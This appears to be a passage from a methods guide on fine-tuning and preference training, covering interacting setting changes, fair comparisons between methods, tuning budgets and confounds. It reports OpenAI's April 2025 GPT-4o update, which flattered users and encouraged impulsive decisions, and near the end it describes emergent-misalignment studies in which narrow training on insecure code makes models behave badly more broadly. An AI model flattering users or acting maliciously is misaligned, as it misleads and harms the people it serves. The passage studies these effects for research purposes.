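| Three-way interaction | −7 minus −7 | 0 |

(Many textbooks halve the two-way figures to put them on the same footing as the main effects. The signs stay the same.)

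The team's 12 points are a sum of these pieces. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the gains from making each change alone, then

$$72 - 60 = a + b + c + I_{AB} + I_{AC} + I_{BC} + I_{ABC}$$

and in the example the right-hand side is 6 + 3 + 2 − 7 + 8 + 0 + 0. The team knows only the left-hand side. It has one equation with seven unknowns, and infinitely many sets of values satisfy it. The count grows quickly, since $k$ on-off changes have $2^k - 1$ effects. Six changes have 63.

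Assumptions narrow the possibilities only slightly. If the team assumes that the changes don't interact, three unknowns remain, and it can conclude that at least one change adds at least 4 points. If it also assumes that no change does harm, each adds between 0 and 12 points. Both assumptions are wrong in the example, where the larger beta adds 3 points at the old learning rate and subtracts 4 at the new one.

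Settings could interact this way in a real DPO run. A lower learning rate and a larger beta can each keep the model closer to the reference model, so either may help if the model has moved too far from it, but both together may keep it too close. Adding general data and lowering the learning rate may instead work better together, because a model that takes smaller steps may need more updates, and more data provides them when the number of epochs is fixed.

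Whether two changes interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose two changes each halve the failure rate, from 40 per cent to 20 and then to 10. Measured in percentage points, whichever change comes first gains 20 and the other gains 10, so the interaction is −10. Measured as a ratio, each change halves the failure rate with or without the other, so there is no interaction. A reversal like B's is an interaction on any scale that keeps results in the same order, because the change helps in one setting and hurts in another.

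### Testing each change alone first

Large interactions can go unnoticed even when a team tests A, B and C separately before combining them. Suppose the separate gains are 6, 3 and 2 points, and two interactions contribute −7 and +8 points when the changes are combined. The interactions almost cancel, so the combined retrain gains 12 points, close to the 11 expected from adding the separate gains, and the changes appear not to interact.

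Choosing the changes that did best alone is no safer. If the team has room for only two, it picks A and B and scores 62, which is worse than A by itself. It leaves out C, which is the weakest change on its own but adds 10 points once the learning rate is lower. Separate tests measure each change with the other settings at their old values, which the released model won't use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

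OpenAI tested and combined changes in much this way for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

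Developers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then merge them into a single model and evaluate it for launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update built this way, which included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once they were combined.

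OpenAI gives the most detail about a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, developers combine several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

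Changes that pass separate tests could still fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest answer beats a flattering one by 3 points under the old reward, and that two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 2 points. The honest answer still wins by 1 point with either signal alone, but the flattering answer wins by 1 point with both. The behaviour flips even though the rewards simply add up, because training favours whichever answer has the higher total. The same flip would occur if one new signal favoured the flattering answer by 4 points and the other had no effect.

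OpenAI has strong evidence about the effect of the update as a whole. The old and new versions behaved differently, and the company judged the old one more balanced. But restoring the old version removed every change at once, so the rollback can't show which part of the update did the harm.

Although each change was "independently tested", the tests show only that it looked good on the measures OpenAI had at the time, not that it was free of sycophancy on its own. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests and small user trials looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check.

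This leaves at least three explanations. Each change may have added a little sycophancy that nobody measured. The changes may have interacted, causing harm only in combination. Or the new feedback signal may have caused nearly all of the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI leans toward the second explanation, which is plausible, but reports no test that would rule out the other two.

The claim about memory is weaker still. OpenAI said it had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* omitted that qualification and reported that the memory feature made the effect even stronger. OpenAI's own explanation also changed within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.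 The longer account kept feedback as the main example but attributed the problem to several changes.

If OpenAI kept the models from its independent tests, it could have scored each one for sycophancy without training anything new. If the model trained with only the feedback signal was sycophantic, that signal would be a likely cause. If none of the models was sycophantic, an interaction between the changes would be the better explanation. OpenAI would learn even more by training a version of the full update without the feedback signal, because comparing the two would measure the signal's effect when combined with the other changes.

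The case also shows a practical drawback of combining changes. OpenAI had no quick way to remove only the harmful part of the update, and a full rollback also undid any improvements from the other changes. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, rolling back first and investigating afterwards was still clearly right.

### Two changes that cancel

A combined change can also hide effects by producing no difference. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in an artificial world small enough to allow hundreds of runs. Its models play text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works. A key opens a locked chest four times in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to succeed. The researchers trained models from scratch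 on games in which players rarely switched to the hammer that early, then tested whether the models would learn to do so through reinforcement learning.

They used GRPO, a method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Before training, the researchers therefore estimated how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switches tools and wins. With their standard configuration, the model had an even chance of learning to switch tools in a run where that number was about 35.

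They then tried two changes, separately and together. One added a KL penalty, and the other divided each advantage by the spread of the rewards in its group, as some forms of GRPO do. Either change alone raised the number of successful groups that a run needed by about half. With both changes, a run needed about as many groups as with neither, which was 35. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would have raised the number by a factor of about 2.25, to nearly 80.

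A team that compared only the original configuration with the one containing both changes would find no difference and might well conclude that neither setting matters. It might then remove the KL penalty from its next project to save computation, keep the divided advantage, and find that its runs fail more often. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could see the cancellation because they trained all four versions: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

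The paper doesn't explain the cancellation, but part of it makes sense. The rewards are all 0 or 1, so their spread within a group is at most about a half, and dividing the advantages by it at least roughly doubles them. The KL penalty stays the same size, so it becomes relatively weaker. That would explain why the division offsets the penalty, but not why it does harm when there is no penalty.

The exact figures probably won't carry over to alignment work. The largest model had 85 million weights, and the KL coefficient was 1, where 0.04 is more usual for this kind of training. The researchers call it a stress test. They estimated the effects from a single curve fitted to 910 runs, which is more than almost any alignment team could train. But both settings are ordinary choices in reinforcement learning, and the experiment measured effects that a two-run comparison would have missed.

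### The case for changing several settings at once

Interactions are also the best argument for changing several settings at once. If two settings work well only together, a team that changes one at a time may reject both.

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *LLMZERO*, using a system they built at Amazon that trains a model with GRPO in stages. After each stage, a second language model examines the training metrics, diagnoses a problem and proposes new settings, and training resumes from a saved checkpoint. They tested the system on chemistry, biomedical questions, music theory and general science, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On the music test, the score rose from 51.4 to 82.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the best configuration from a random search. In all four tasks, the stage transition with the largest gain changed three or more settings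 together.

The reasoning behind such a change is sensible. Progress had stalled in the chemistry task. A higher learning rate might restart it but could also make the model diverge from its starting point, so the system raised the KL penalty at the same time. Fang and colleagues argue that tuning each setting separately would be unlikely to find such a combination.

Their count supports the point less well than it seems to. All thirteen transitions on the four best paths changed at least three settings, so there were no smaller changes to compare with the transition that had the highest gain. Two of the thirteen lowered the validation score, so changing many settings didn't guarantee a gain. The chemistry transition that raised the learning rate and the KL penalty also changed four other settings, including the batch size and the number of attempts per problem.

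The music task shows how hard it is to assign credit within a path.

| Stage | What differed | Training steps | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default settings | 20 | 70.0% |
| 2 | Lower learning rate, doubled KL penalty, tighter limits on updates, normalised advantages, higher sampling temperature | 20 | 67.2% |
| 3 | Learning rate and KL penalty back to their defaults, looser limit on updates | 100 | 83.0% |
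| 4 | Learning rate and KL penalty as in stage 2, longer answers allowed, lower temperature, tighter limit on updates | 61 | 87.0% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that stage 2 constrained the model too much and that loosening the settings caused the recovery. They may be right, but stage 3 also trained for five times as many steps, and some of its gain of almost 16 points could have come from the longer training. Resuming from the same checkpoint with the stage 2 settings, for the same 100 steps, would have tested this. The paper's ablations remove parts of the search system, such as its ability to read plots or to train in stages, but don't vary the individual settings. The paper is also inconsistent about what stage 3 changed. In one passage stage 3 keeps the higher temperature, and in another it raises the temperature.

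A further experiment in the paper comes closer to attributing the gains. It applied the four-stage schedule found for music, unchanged, to the other three tasks and compared it with a plainer schedule that only increased the permitted answer length and the number of attempts per problem. On general science, the full schedule scored 58.3 per cent and the plain one 58.4, both close to the 58.5 from a complete search, so the changes to the learning rate and KL penalty apparently added nothing there. On chemistry, the full schedule did better, by 41.3 to 36.6. On biomedical questions, it did slightly worse, and both schedules scored below an ordinary fixed configuration. The two schedules also differ in how long they let answers become, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra changes, but it suggests that their value depends heavily on the task.

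LLMZero can still find good configurations without isolating the effect of each setting. Its search on the music task found a much better model in ten runs, which used 4,159 GPU-hours, or about 416 each. Stage 2 alone changed six settings, and running all 64 combinations at that average would take over 26,000 GPU-hours, more than six times as many as the entire search. A fractional design, which runs a chosen subset of the combinations, would need far fewer.

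Advice to alignment researchers also favours speed. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) recommends getting feedback as quickly as possible and running many experiments. He notes that many ideas sound reasonable, but the first one that works may be the fifth or the twentieth on the list, so researchers need "a lot of shots on goal". He suggests keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that one can run overnight and the next can start the following evening. A course from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, likewise teaches quick iteration and choosing experiments for the information they yield.

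This advice is only sometimes a reason to combine changes. Perez doesn't discuss changing several settings at once. Much of what he recommends, such as using smaller models, fewer test examples, and LoRA instead of full training, reduces the compute each run needs, so a team that follows it can do more separate runs. If the aim is to learn as much as possible per day, a combined retrain that fails is a poor experiment, because the team can't tell whether one bad change spoiled two good ones.

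### When a combined retrain is the right choice

A combined retrain makes most sense when the team needs a better model more than an explanation, when a single run is expensive, and when the old model remains available if the new one is worse. It also helps if the team already has some reason to expect each change to help, such as a result from the checks in the previous section.

When settings have to change together, as LoRA rank and learning rate do, a team can treat them as one change and credit the gain to the combination. Similarly, when a search produces a configuration, as LLMZero's does, the team can credit the gain to the whole configuration.

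If the two configurations differ only in A, B and C, and the difference in score is larger than chance would produce, then the three changes together caused the 12-point gain for this starting model on this evaluation. This claim is narrower than the usual write-up but still useful, and the team can make it without knowing any of the seven separate effects. The team can't say that each change helped, that all three are necessary, or that the new configuration is the best of the eight. It also can't assign each change a share of the 12 points, because that takes further runs and a rule for dividing the credit.

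A combined retrain is a poor choice when a change might do harm that the evaluation doesn't cover. The gain from the good changes can then lead developers to release the model with a harmful change that the headline score doesn't reflect. OpenAI's update, for example, looked good on nearly everything the company measured. The evaluation would miss the harm even if the change were tested alone, but combining changes makes the problem harder to repair once users find it.

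If the team in the invented example stops at 72, its model scores 4 points below the configuration it never ran. Filling in the table would take six more runs. At the size of Olmo 3 Think, where one SFT run took about 9,200 GPU-hours, that is roughly 55,000 GPU-hours for 4 points, and many teams would reasonably release the model they have. With a small LoRA model that trains overnight, the same six runs take less than a week on one machine, so compute is no longer much of a reason to skip them.

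## What makes a comparison between fine-tuning methods unfair?

A researcher who compares two fine-tuning methods wants to know whether the method caused the difference in score. Any other difference between the runs that could explain the result is a *confound*. Giving both methods the same learning rate, beta and number of epochs can make the comparison less fair, because settings that suit one method may be bad for another.

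In the same invented example, the eight configurations of the team's method score between 60, at the original settings, and 76. Suppose a rival method scores 70 at the original settings, and no change of settings improves it. Comparing the methods at identical settings, the original ones, puts the rival 10 points ahead, but it is 6 points behind when each method uses its best settings. A team that is able to tune needs the comparison at best settings.

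The gap between good and bad settings for a method can be larger than the method's gain. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and beta at each size. At 4 billion weights, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart. (Elo is a rating scale from chess. A gap of 295 points means that the better model should win about 84.5 per cent of comparisons.) DPO improved on the SFT model it started from by only 176 points, and the worst combinations ended up below that SFT model. A researcher who tested DPO with only one of those combinations would conclude that it makes the model worse.

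### Tuning budgets

Tuning each method separately solves this problem only if the searches are comparable. Suppose two equally good methods both have the eight scores from the invented example. The table shows the best score a researcher can expect after trying some of the eight configurations at random.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 72.6 |
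| 8 | 76.0 |

Someone who tries all eight for a new method but only one for the old method will, on average, report a gain of about 10 points even when the two methods are equally good. Evaluation noise doesn't contribute to this gain, since the scores in the example don't vary. Melis and colleagues exposed this mistake in language modelling.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* is an example of equal tuning for preference methods. It tested each of eight methods with at least 24 combinations of settings, drawn from at least six betas and four learning rates. Many advantages that earlier papers had claimed then disappeared. When Llama 3.2 3B was trained to summarise Reddit posts, seven methods beat the reference summaries in 90.2 to 92.6 per cent of comparisons, and the eighth did so in 87.2 per cent.

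On harder data, one difference remained, between *pairwise* and *pointwise* methods. Four of the methods, including DPO, are pairwise, so their loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The other four are pointwise, and push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 per cent on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with an LLM judge, and the pointwise methods scored 13.5 to 17.3. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, this one separates the scores best, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation, but the smaller Llama model gave mixed results.

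The eight methods also differ in other ways, so this grouping alone would be weak evidence. The researchers also wrote pairwise and pointwise versions of two further losses, and the pairwise versions again performed better. They attribute this to pointwise losses using some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. The model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't do either job well on very hard ones, so the difference should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

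Giving every method 24 runs is only one way to make a comparison equal. SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, has an extra setting, so the same number of runs covers its options more thinly. Methods also differ in how much compute each run needs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports 2.8 GPU-hours for a reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-weight model and 0.23 for an SFT run on the same model. With equal numbers of runs, reinforcement learning would therefore get about twelve times the compute. Researchers could instead equalize compute, which would allow about twelve SFT runs for each reinforcement learning run. Either rule is defensible, but researchers should say which one they used.

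Some methods contain another method, which makes the budget harder to count. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then goes back to the starting model and trains it with DPO, using the first result as the reference model. The paper tunes every method the same way. It fixes the learning rate, finds the best beta (and SimPO's extra setting), and then finds the best learning rate for those settings. But a Pre-DPO model gets two rounds of training and two searches, while plain DPO gets one of each. Pre-DPO gained 2.5 points on average on AlpacaEval 2. Giving plain DPO a second search of the same size would show whether extra tuning explains any of that gain.

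Comparing only the best scores after many tuning runs also hides how sensitive each method is to its settings. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that SimPO, DPO and a length-normalised version of DPO perform about equally at their best settings, but behave very differently away from them. A team that can do only three runs should probably prefer the method whose performance drops least when the settings are poorly chosen.

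Researchers usually skip these steps because they require a lot of compute. In the DPO landscape study, the 18 runs at 4 billion weights took 1,787 H100 GPU-hours, or about 100 each. At that rate, 24 runs for each of eight methods would take about 19,000 GPU-hours. Shorter runs can reduce this total. After 600 of roughly 2,031 training steps, the ranking of configurations already resembled the final one, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size (1 would mean an identical order). At 4 billion weights, the leader at step 600 was also the best at the end. Researchers can therefore drop weak configurations early, but stopping every method at the same step puts methods that improve slowly at first at a disadvantage.

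A comparison can also be unfair if the methods are tuned on a poor measure. Mahadik and colleagues found that the configuration with the lowest validation loss lay, on average, 62 per cent of the way from the best to the worst on chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion weights, it was the worst. Losses at different betas aren't comparable because the DPO loss contains beta, but even among runs with the same beta, the loss didn't reliably predict benchmark results. The choice of benchmark matters as well. At 4 billion weights, the best learning rate was 0.0000004 on chat benchmarks but five times higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

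### The same beta on different scales

Several preference methods have a setting called beta, and giving them all a beta of 0.1 looks like equal treatment. But the letter has a different job in each loss. SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin, the extra setting mentioned above. DPO multiplies beta by a gap that it sums over all the tokens, but SimPO multiplies it by a gap in the *average* per token. IPO, another relative of DPO, uses a squared loss and lets beta set a target for the gap.

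| Method | What beta does | What a beta of 0.1 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Multiplies the total gap Δ | The push on a pair falls to half its initial strength when Δ reaches about 11 log units |
| IPO | Sets a target of 1/(2β) for Δ | A total gap of 5 log units |
| SimPO | Multiplies the average gap per token | With γ at 0.5, a gap of 5 log units *per token* |

For two answers of 200 tokens each, SimPO's target is 1,000 log units in total, so a typical token of the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. With a beta of 2.5 and the same margin, the target is 0.2 log units per token. A typical preferred token would then have to be about 22 per cent more probable than a typical rejected one, which a model can achieve. Researchers who tune SimPO commonly search betas from 2.0 to 2.5.

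ORPO and ASFT, two methods that merge SFT and preference training into one stage, originally had no such beta, although some codebases use the name for the weight of one term in the loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* added a true beta to both. Setting it to 1 reproduces the original preference losses. Tuning it raised AlpacaEval 2 scores with Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On the summarising task, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points, so a comparison that left ASFT's beta at 1 would have greatly understated how well the method can perform.

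### The OXRL study

OXRL, Li's framework of 51 training algorithms in one codebase, is the most ambitious attempt to hold everything constant. The core experiment used about 55 runs to compare eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Another 100 runs trained plain DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-weight model, with five seeds each. Including ablations, the study took about 240 runs. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the models were trained on its training problems. All the algorithms shared an optimiser, a learning rate of 0.000001 and three epochs.

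Li finds that none of the variants significantly outperformed plain DPO, and that SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The ranking also reversed with model size, with SimPO last at 1.5 billion weights and first at 7 billion. Li infers that researchers should spend less effort on new loss functions, which he estimates change accuracy by about one point, and more on scale and data.

The first conclusion depends on a strict statistical test. Making 19 comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 to get about 0.0026. ORPO scored 53.9 per cent against DPO's 49.8, but the p-value was 0.013, too high to pass. When scores vary between seeds by about two points, as they typically do here, a variant has to beat DPO by more than five points to pass. Li says that five seeds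 give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right at this threshold.

No variant passed a demanding test, but some may still be better than DPO. IPO is a good candidate because, in a separate comparison with three seeds, its worst seed scored 52.0 and DPO's best scored 49.6. Four variants beat DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points in the main sweep, so one point seems to underestimate how much the loss function can improve the score.

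SimPO's poor result is harder to interpret. Li says that each variant used its published default settings, but the configuration for the comparison of eight algorithms lists SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the combination in the table above whose target is practically out of reach. SimPO scored 38.7 per cent in that comparison and 38.2 per cent in the sweep of variants, so both probably used the same values. The experiment therefore shows that SimPO does badly on this model at a beta of 0.1, but it is weak evidence of how SimPO would do with a sensible beta. A beta of 0.1 doesn't always ruin the method, since SimPO won at 7 billion weights with the same setting.

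Software bugs can also make a comparison unfair. OXRL uses the PyTorch library, whose component for ordering the training data uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes another. OXRL didn't pass one, so runs with different seeds were exact copies, and DPO scored 51.18 per cent on all three seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. Li found and reported the bug, then retrained the five offline methods (those that learn from stored answers) at that size. With the seeds working, DPO scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2 per cent, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4 to 38.7 per cent. SFT still ranked first and SimPO last.

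Li didn't rerun the 7-billion-weight models, so each of their scores effectively comes from a single seed. In the sweep, 12 of the 20 variants had identical final losses on all five seeds, which suggests that the bug affected them, but the results table shows accuracies that vary between seeds for every variant. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A shared codebase helps by removing differences between codebases, but it also exposes every method to the same bugs. The comparison can then look well controlled even though its error bars are meaningless.

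### Did the ranking really reverse with size?

Several other things changed between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The smaller models trained all their weights and the 7-billion-weight model used LoRA, because full training didn't fit on the hardware. To separate the two, Li trained the 3-billion-weight model both ways and calls the result a 2×2 factorial, a design that crosses two sizes with two ways of training. But one of its four cells is empty. Whether LoRA's effect depends on size is an interaction, and computing it takes all four scores:

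$$I = (y_{\mathrm{7B,\,LoRA}} - y_{\mathrm{7B,\,full}}) - (y_{\mathrm{3B,\,LoRA}} - y_{\mathrm{3B,\,full}})$$

DPO scored 83.9 with LoRA at 7 billion weights. At 3 billion, it scored 16.0 with LoRA and 14.4 with full training. There is no known score for full training at 7 billion. Li concedes this, but argues that LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal because it made no detectable difference at 3 billion. That argument assumes that LoRA's effect changes little with model size, which the experiment can't measure without the missing score.

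The 3-billion-weight model was also poorly suited to testing the effect of LoRA, because it rarely wrote answers in the required format and so scored very low. Before training, it got 10.7 per cent right under strict scoring, which demands the format, and 62.9 per cent under flexible scoring, which accepts a number found elsewhere in the answer. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0 but lowered the flexible one to 44.3, so whether SFT helped depends on which score is used. In the original runs, SFT scored 18.04 both with and without LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.90 both times. These identical scores may be coincidence, or a sign that the runs with and without LoRA differed less than intended.

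The learning rate also complicates the comparison. In the Muon study described earlier, the best learning rate for LoRA on mathematics data was 0.0003 at rank 32. OXRL used rank 16 and a learning rate 300 times lower. The two studies used different models and software, but SFT's gain of only 0.6 points at 7 billion weights may well mean that the model had barely begun to train.

Format matters at 7 billion weights too. The table gives Li's scores from the original runs under both kinds of scoring.

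| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO is last at 1.5 billion weights and fourth of five at 7 billion, so its rise to first place comes from how the scorer reads the answers. Li notes that format contributes to the reversal. SFT falls from first to last under both kinds of scoring, so its fall needs another explanation.

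In this study, SFT trained the model on GSM8K's worked solutions, while the preference methods trained it on pairs of answers the model had written itself. SFT and DPO therefore differed in both method and data. A weak model can learn from the worked solutions, but a model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain nothing from imitating them. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on its own correct answers would test this.

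OXRL also compares its five methods on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. Their scores are within 0.54 points of each other, and the sampling error of a single score is about 0.6 points, so their ranking, which Li presents as another reversal, is probably noise. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, no method scored much differently from the untrained model. No test covered refusals, sycophancy or conversation, so alignment researchers can learn little from the results about the behaviour they care about.

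*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, which compares eight equally tuned methods, provides better support for OXRL's caution about new loss functions.

### Starting model and data

The starting model can account for the whole difference between two methods. ORPO's original recipe starts from a base model without SFT. On Llama 3.1 8B, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* measured 14.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 for that recipe and 23.4 per cent for DPO, which started from an SFT model. ORPO's preference loss scored 24.1 per cent when it also started from the SFT model and its built-in SFT term was removed, so the original deficit of almost nine points came from the rest of the recipe, not the preference loss.

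Which settings work well depends on the size of the starting model. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine combinations of learning rate and beta at five model sizes. On chat benchmarks, the rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights agreed, as did those at 4, 8 and 14 billion, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, ranging from −0.13 to −0.72. On the average of all benchmarks, the best combination at 1.7 billion weights was the worst at 4 billion. A researcher who tunes on a small model to save money and reuses the settings on a larger one can easily handicap a method, and may handicap one method more than another.

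Each combination had only one training seed, so some of the disagreement is due to chance. But chance would mostly pull the correlations towards zero and wouldn't make all six negative. The evidence is weakest for the 0.6-billion-weight model, because two LLM judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27, compared with 0.90 or more for the larger models.

The best settings also changed with the preference data. The researchers repeated the nine combinations on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback. The combination that had done best on the first dataset, Dolci, was still the best at 0.6 billion weights but was the worst at 8 and 14 billion. However, the UltraFeedback runs had 469 updates instead of about 2,031, and a shorter limit on the length of examples. The larger models did best on UltraFeedback with the highest learning rate tested, as one would expect with fewer updates. Training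 on a random 60,000 pairs from Dolci, the number in UltraFeedback, would show how much of the change comes from the length of training.

The same problem arises when researchers compare datasets and hold the method fixed. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compares two sets of 1,000 SFT examples. People chose the LIMA examples by hand for quality and variety, while Alpaca-Longest contains the longest examples from a larger, machine-written set. An earlier paper had found Alpaca-Longest better. Moon and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on each set under all 16 combinations of two learning rates, two learning rate schedules, two batch sizes and two numbers of epochs. GPT-4o then judged the answers on three benchmarks.

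Five of the settings favoured Alpaca-Longest on all three benchmarks, and two favoured LIMA on all three. A researcher using an ordinary configuration could therefore have reported either dataset as the better one. Even among models trained on the same dataset, LIMA, one setting beat another on 146 of 180 prompts and lost on 27.

Earlier papers give no standard settings. Moon and colleagues found ten that trained this same model on about 1,000 examples, with 3 to 15 epochs, batch sizes of 8 to 128 and learning rates that varied fivefold. Seven of the ten used three epochs. At a batch size of 128, three epochs on 1,000 examples give only about 24 updates. The best settings in the experiment used 15 epochs, so many of those papers probably judged their data using barely trained models.

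Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best setting found for each. When they did so, Alpaca-Longest came out ahead, as in the earlier paper. They report no runs repeated with different seeds, and if two datasets are nearly equal, each will win at some settings by chance. Agreement between the three benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because all three test the same two trained models. The reversals may therefore be due partly to chance and partly to the settings, and either makes a single run unreliable.

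### Prompt templates and judges

The prompt can affect a score as much as the required format did for OXRL's 3-billion-weight model. Li tested the smallest model with no worked examples in the prompt, and the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models with eight. Worked examples show a model the expected format, so they help most when training hasn't already taught it. The difference in prompts therefore also affects any comparison of methods across those sizes.

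Testing every model with the same template can still favour one method. If one method's training data use the test's format and another's don't, the first gets credit for producing that format, even though a single line of instructions might have been enough for the other to do the same. Researchers can check for this without any training by scoring the same answers both strictly and flexibly, as Li did, or by testing every model with two or three templates.

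The choice of judge can make a comparison unfair. Moon and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini as judges and found a correlation of only 0.559 between their verdicts. GPT-4o mini cost $1.44 for a job that cost $11.25 with GPT-4o, so there is an obvious reason to switch. Two comparisons may therefore disagree only because they used different judges. A judge can also treat models unequally within one comparison, for example by preferring longer answers or by refusing to score some answers, as Manacá's judge did. Agreement between two judges, as in the DPO landscape study, makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the result, though both may share a bias.

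### Optimisers, LoRA and emergent misalignment

Most of these studies measure helpfulness or mathematical ability. The optimiser and the LoRA rank may matter more for safety than researchers tend to assume. The evidence comes from studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, varied four optimisers, four sizes of Qwen3, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes in a single sweep. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold with the optimiser. It was lowest with Muon, which spreads each update evenly over many directions in weight space, and highest with Lion, which uses only the signs of its averaged gradients. Model size hardly mattered. Across 12 models from three families, all those with more than a billion weights had roughly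 the same rate.

An optimiser that learns the training task better might strengthen every effect of training, including misalignment. The study therefore compared runs that had reached the same training loss, and the optimisers still differed substantially in how much misalignment they caused. The learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through their effect on the loss.

The researchers also have a partial explanation. Adam and Lion concentrate LoRA's changes in a few directions, while Muon spreads them out. When the researchers added a penalty for concentration, misalignment fell substantially for Adam and Lion with almost no increase in training loss, and Adam's misalignment from insecure code disappeared. This direct test of the suspected cause is much better evidence than the match between the two rankings. But Lion with the penalty still fell well short of Muon. Plain SGD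 had the most concentrated changes, and it did worse with the penalty. The SGD runs also had far higher losses than the others, so that part of the comparison is hard to interpret.

The optimisers ran in their default configurations with little tuning, which is the unequal treatment described at the start of this section. Matching the training loss only partly corrects for this, because two runs can reach the same loss after moving the model by different amounts. A sevenfold difference is large enough that tuning may not remove it, but tuning each optimiser separately would be the natural next experiment.

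LoRA's rank may matter too. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. He hypothesized that a model with few adjustable weights can't learn insecure coding as a separate skill, and instead amplifies a malicious persona it already has. He expected the model to learn little at very low ranks, and to learn the skill without amplifying the persona at very high ranks. Misalignment should therefore peak in between, and it peaked at a rank of about 50.

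The fall after that peak has at least two other possible causes. Above rank 192 the model no longer fitted in memory, and the software couldn't split it across GPUs, so Cundy stored its weights in 4-bit precision for the five highest ranks. Those runs therefore differ from the rest in both rank and precision. The scoring may also have missed some misaligned answers at high ranks. An answer counts as misaligned only if the judge finds it coherent, and models that had learned the coding task better more often answered ordinary questions with code, which the judge tends to mark as incoherent.

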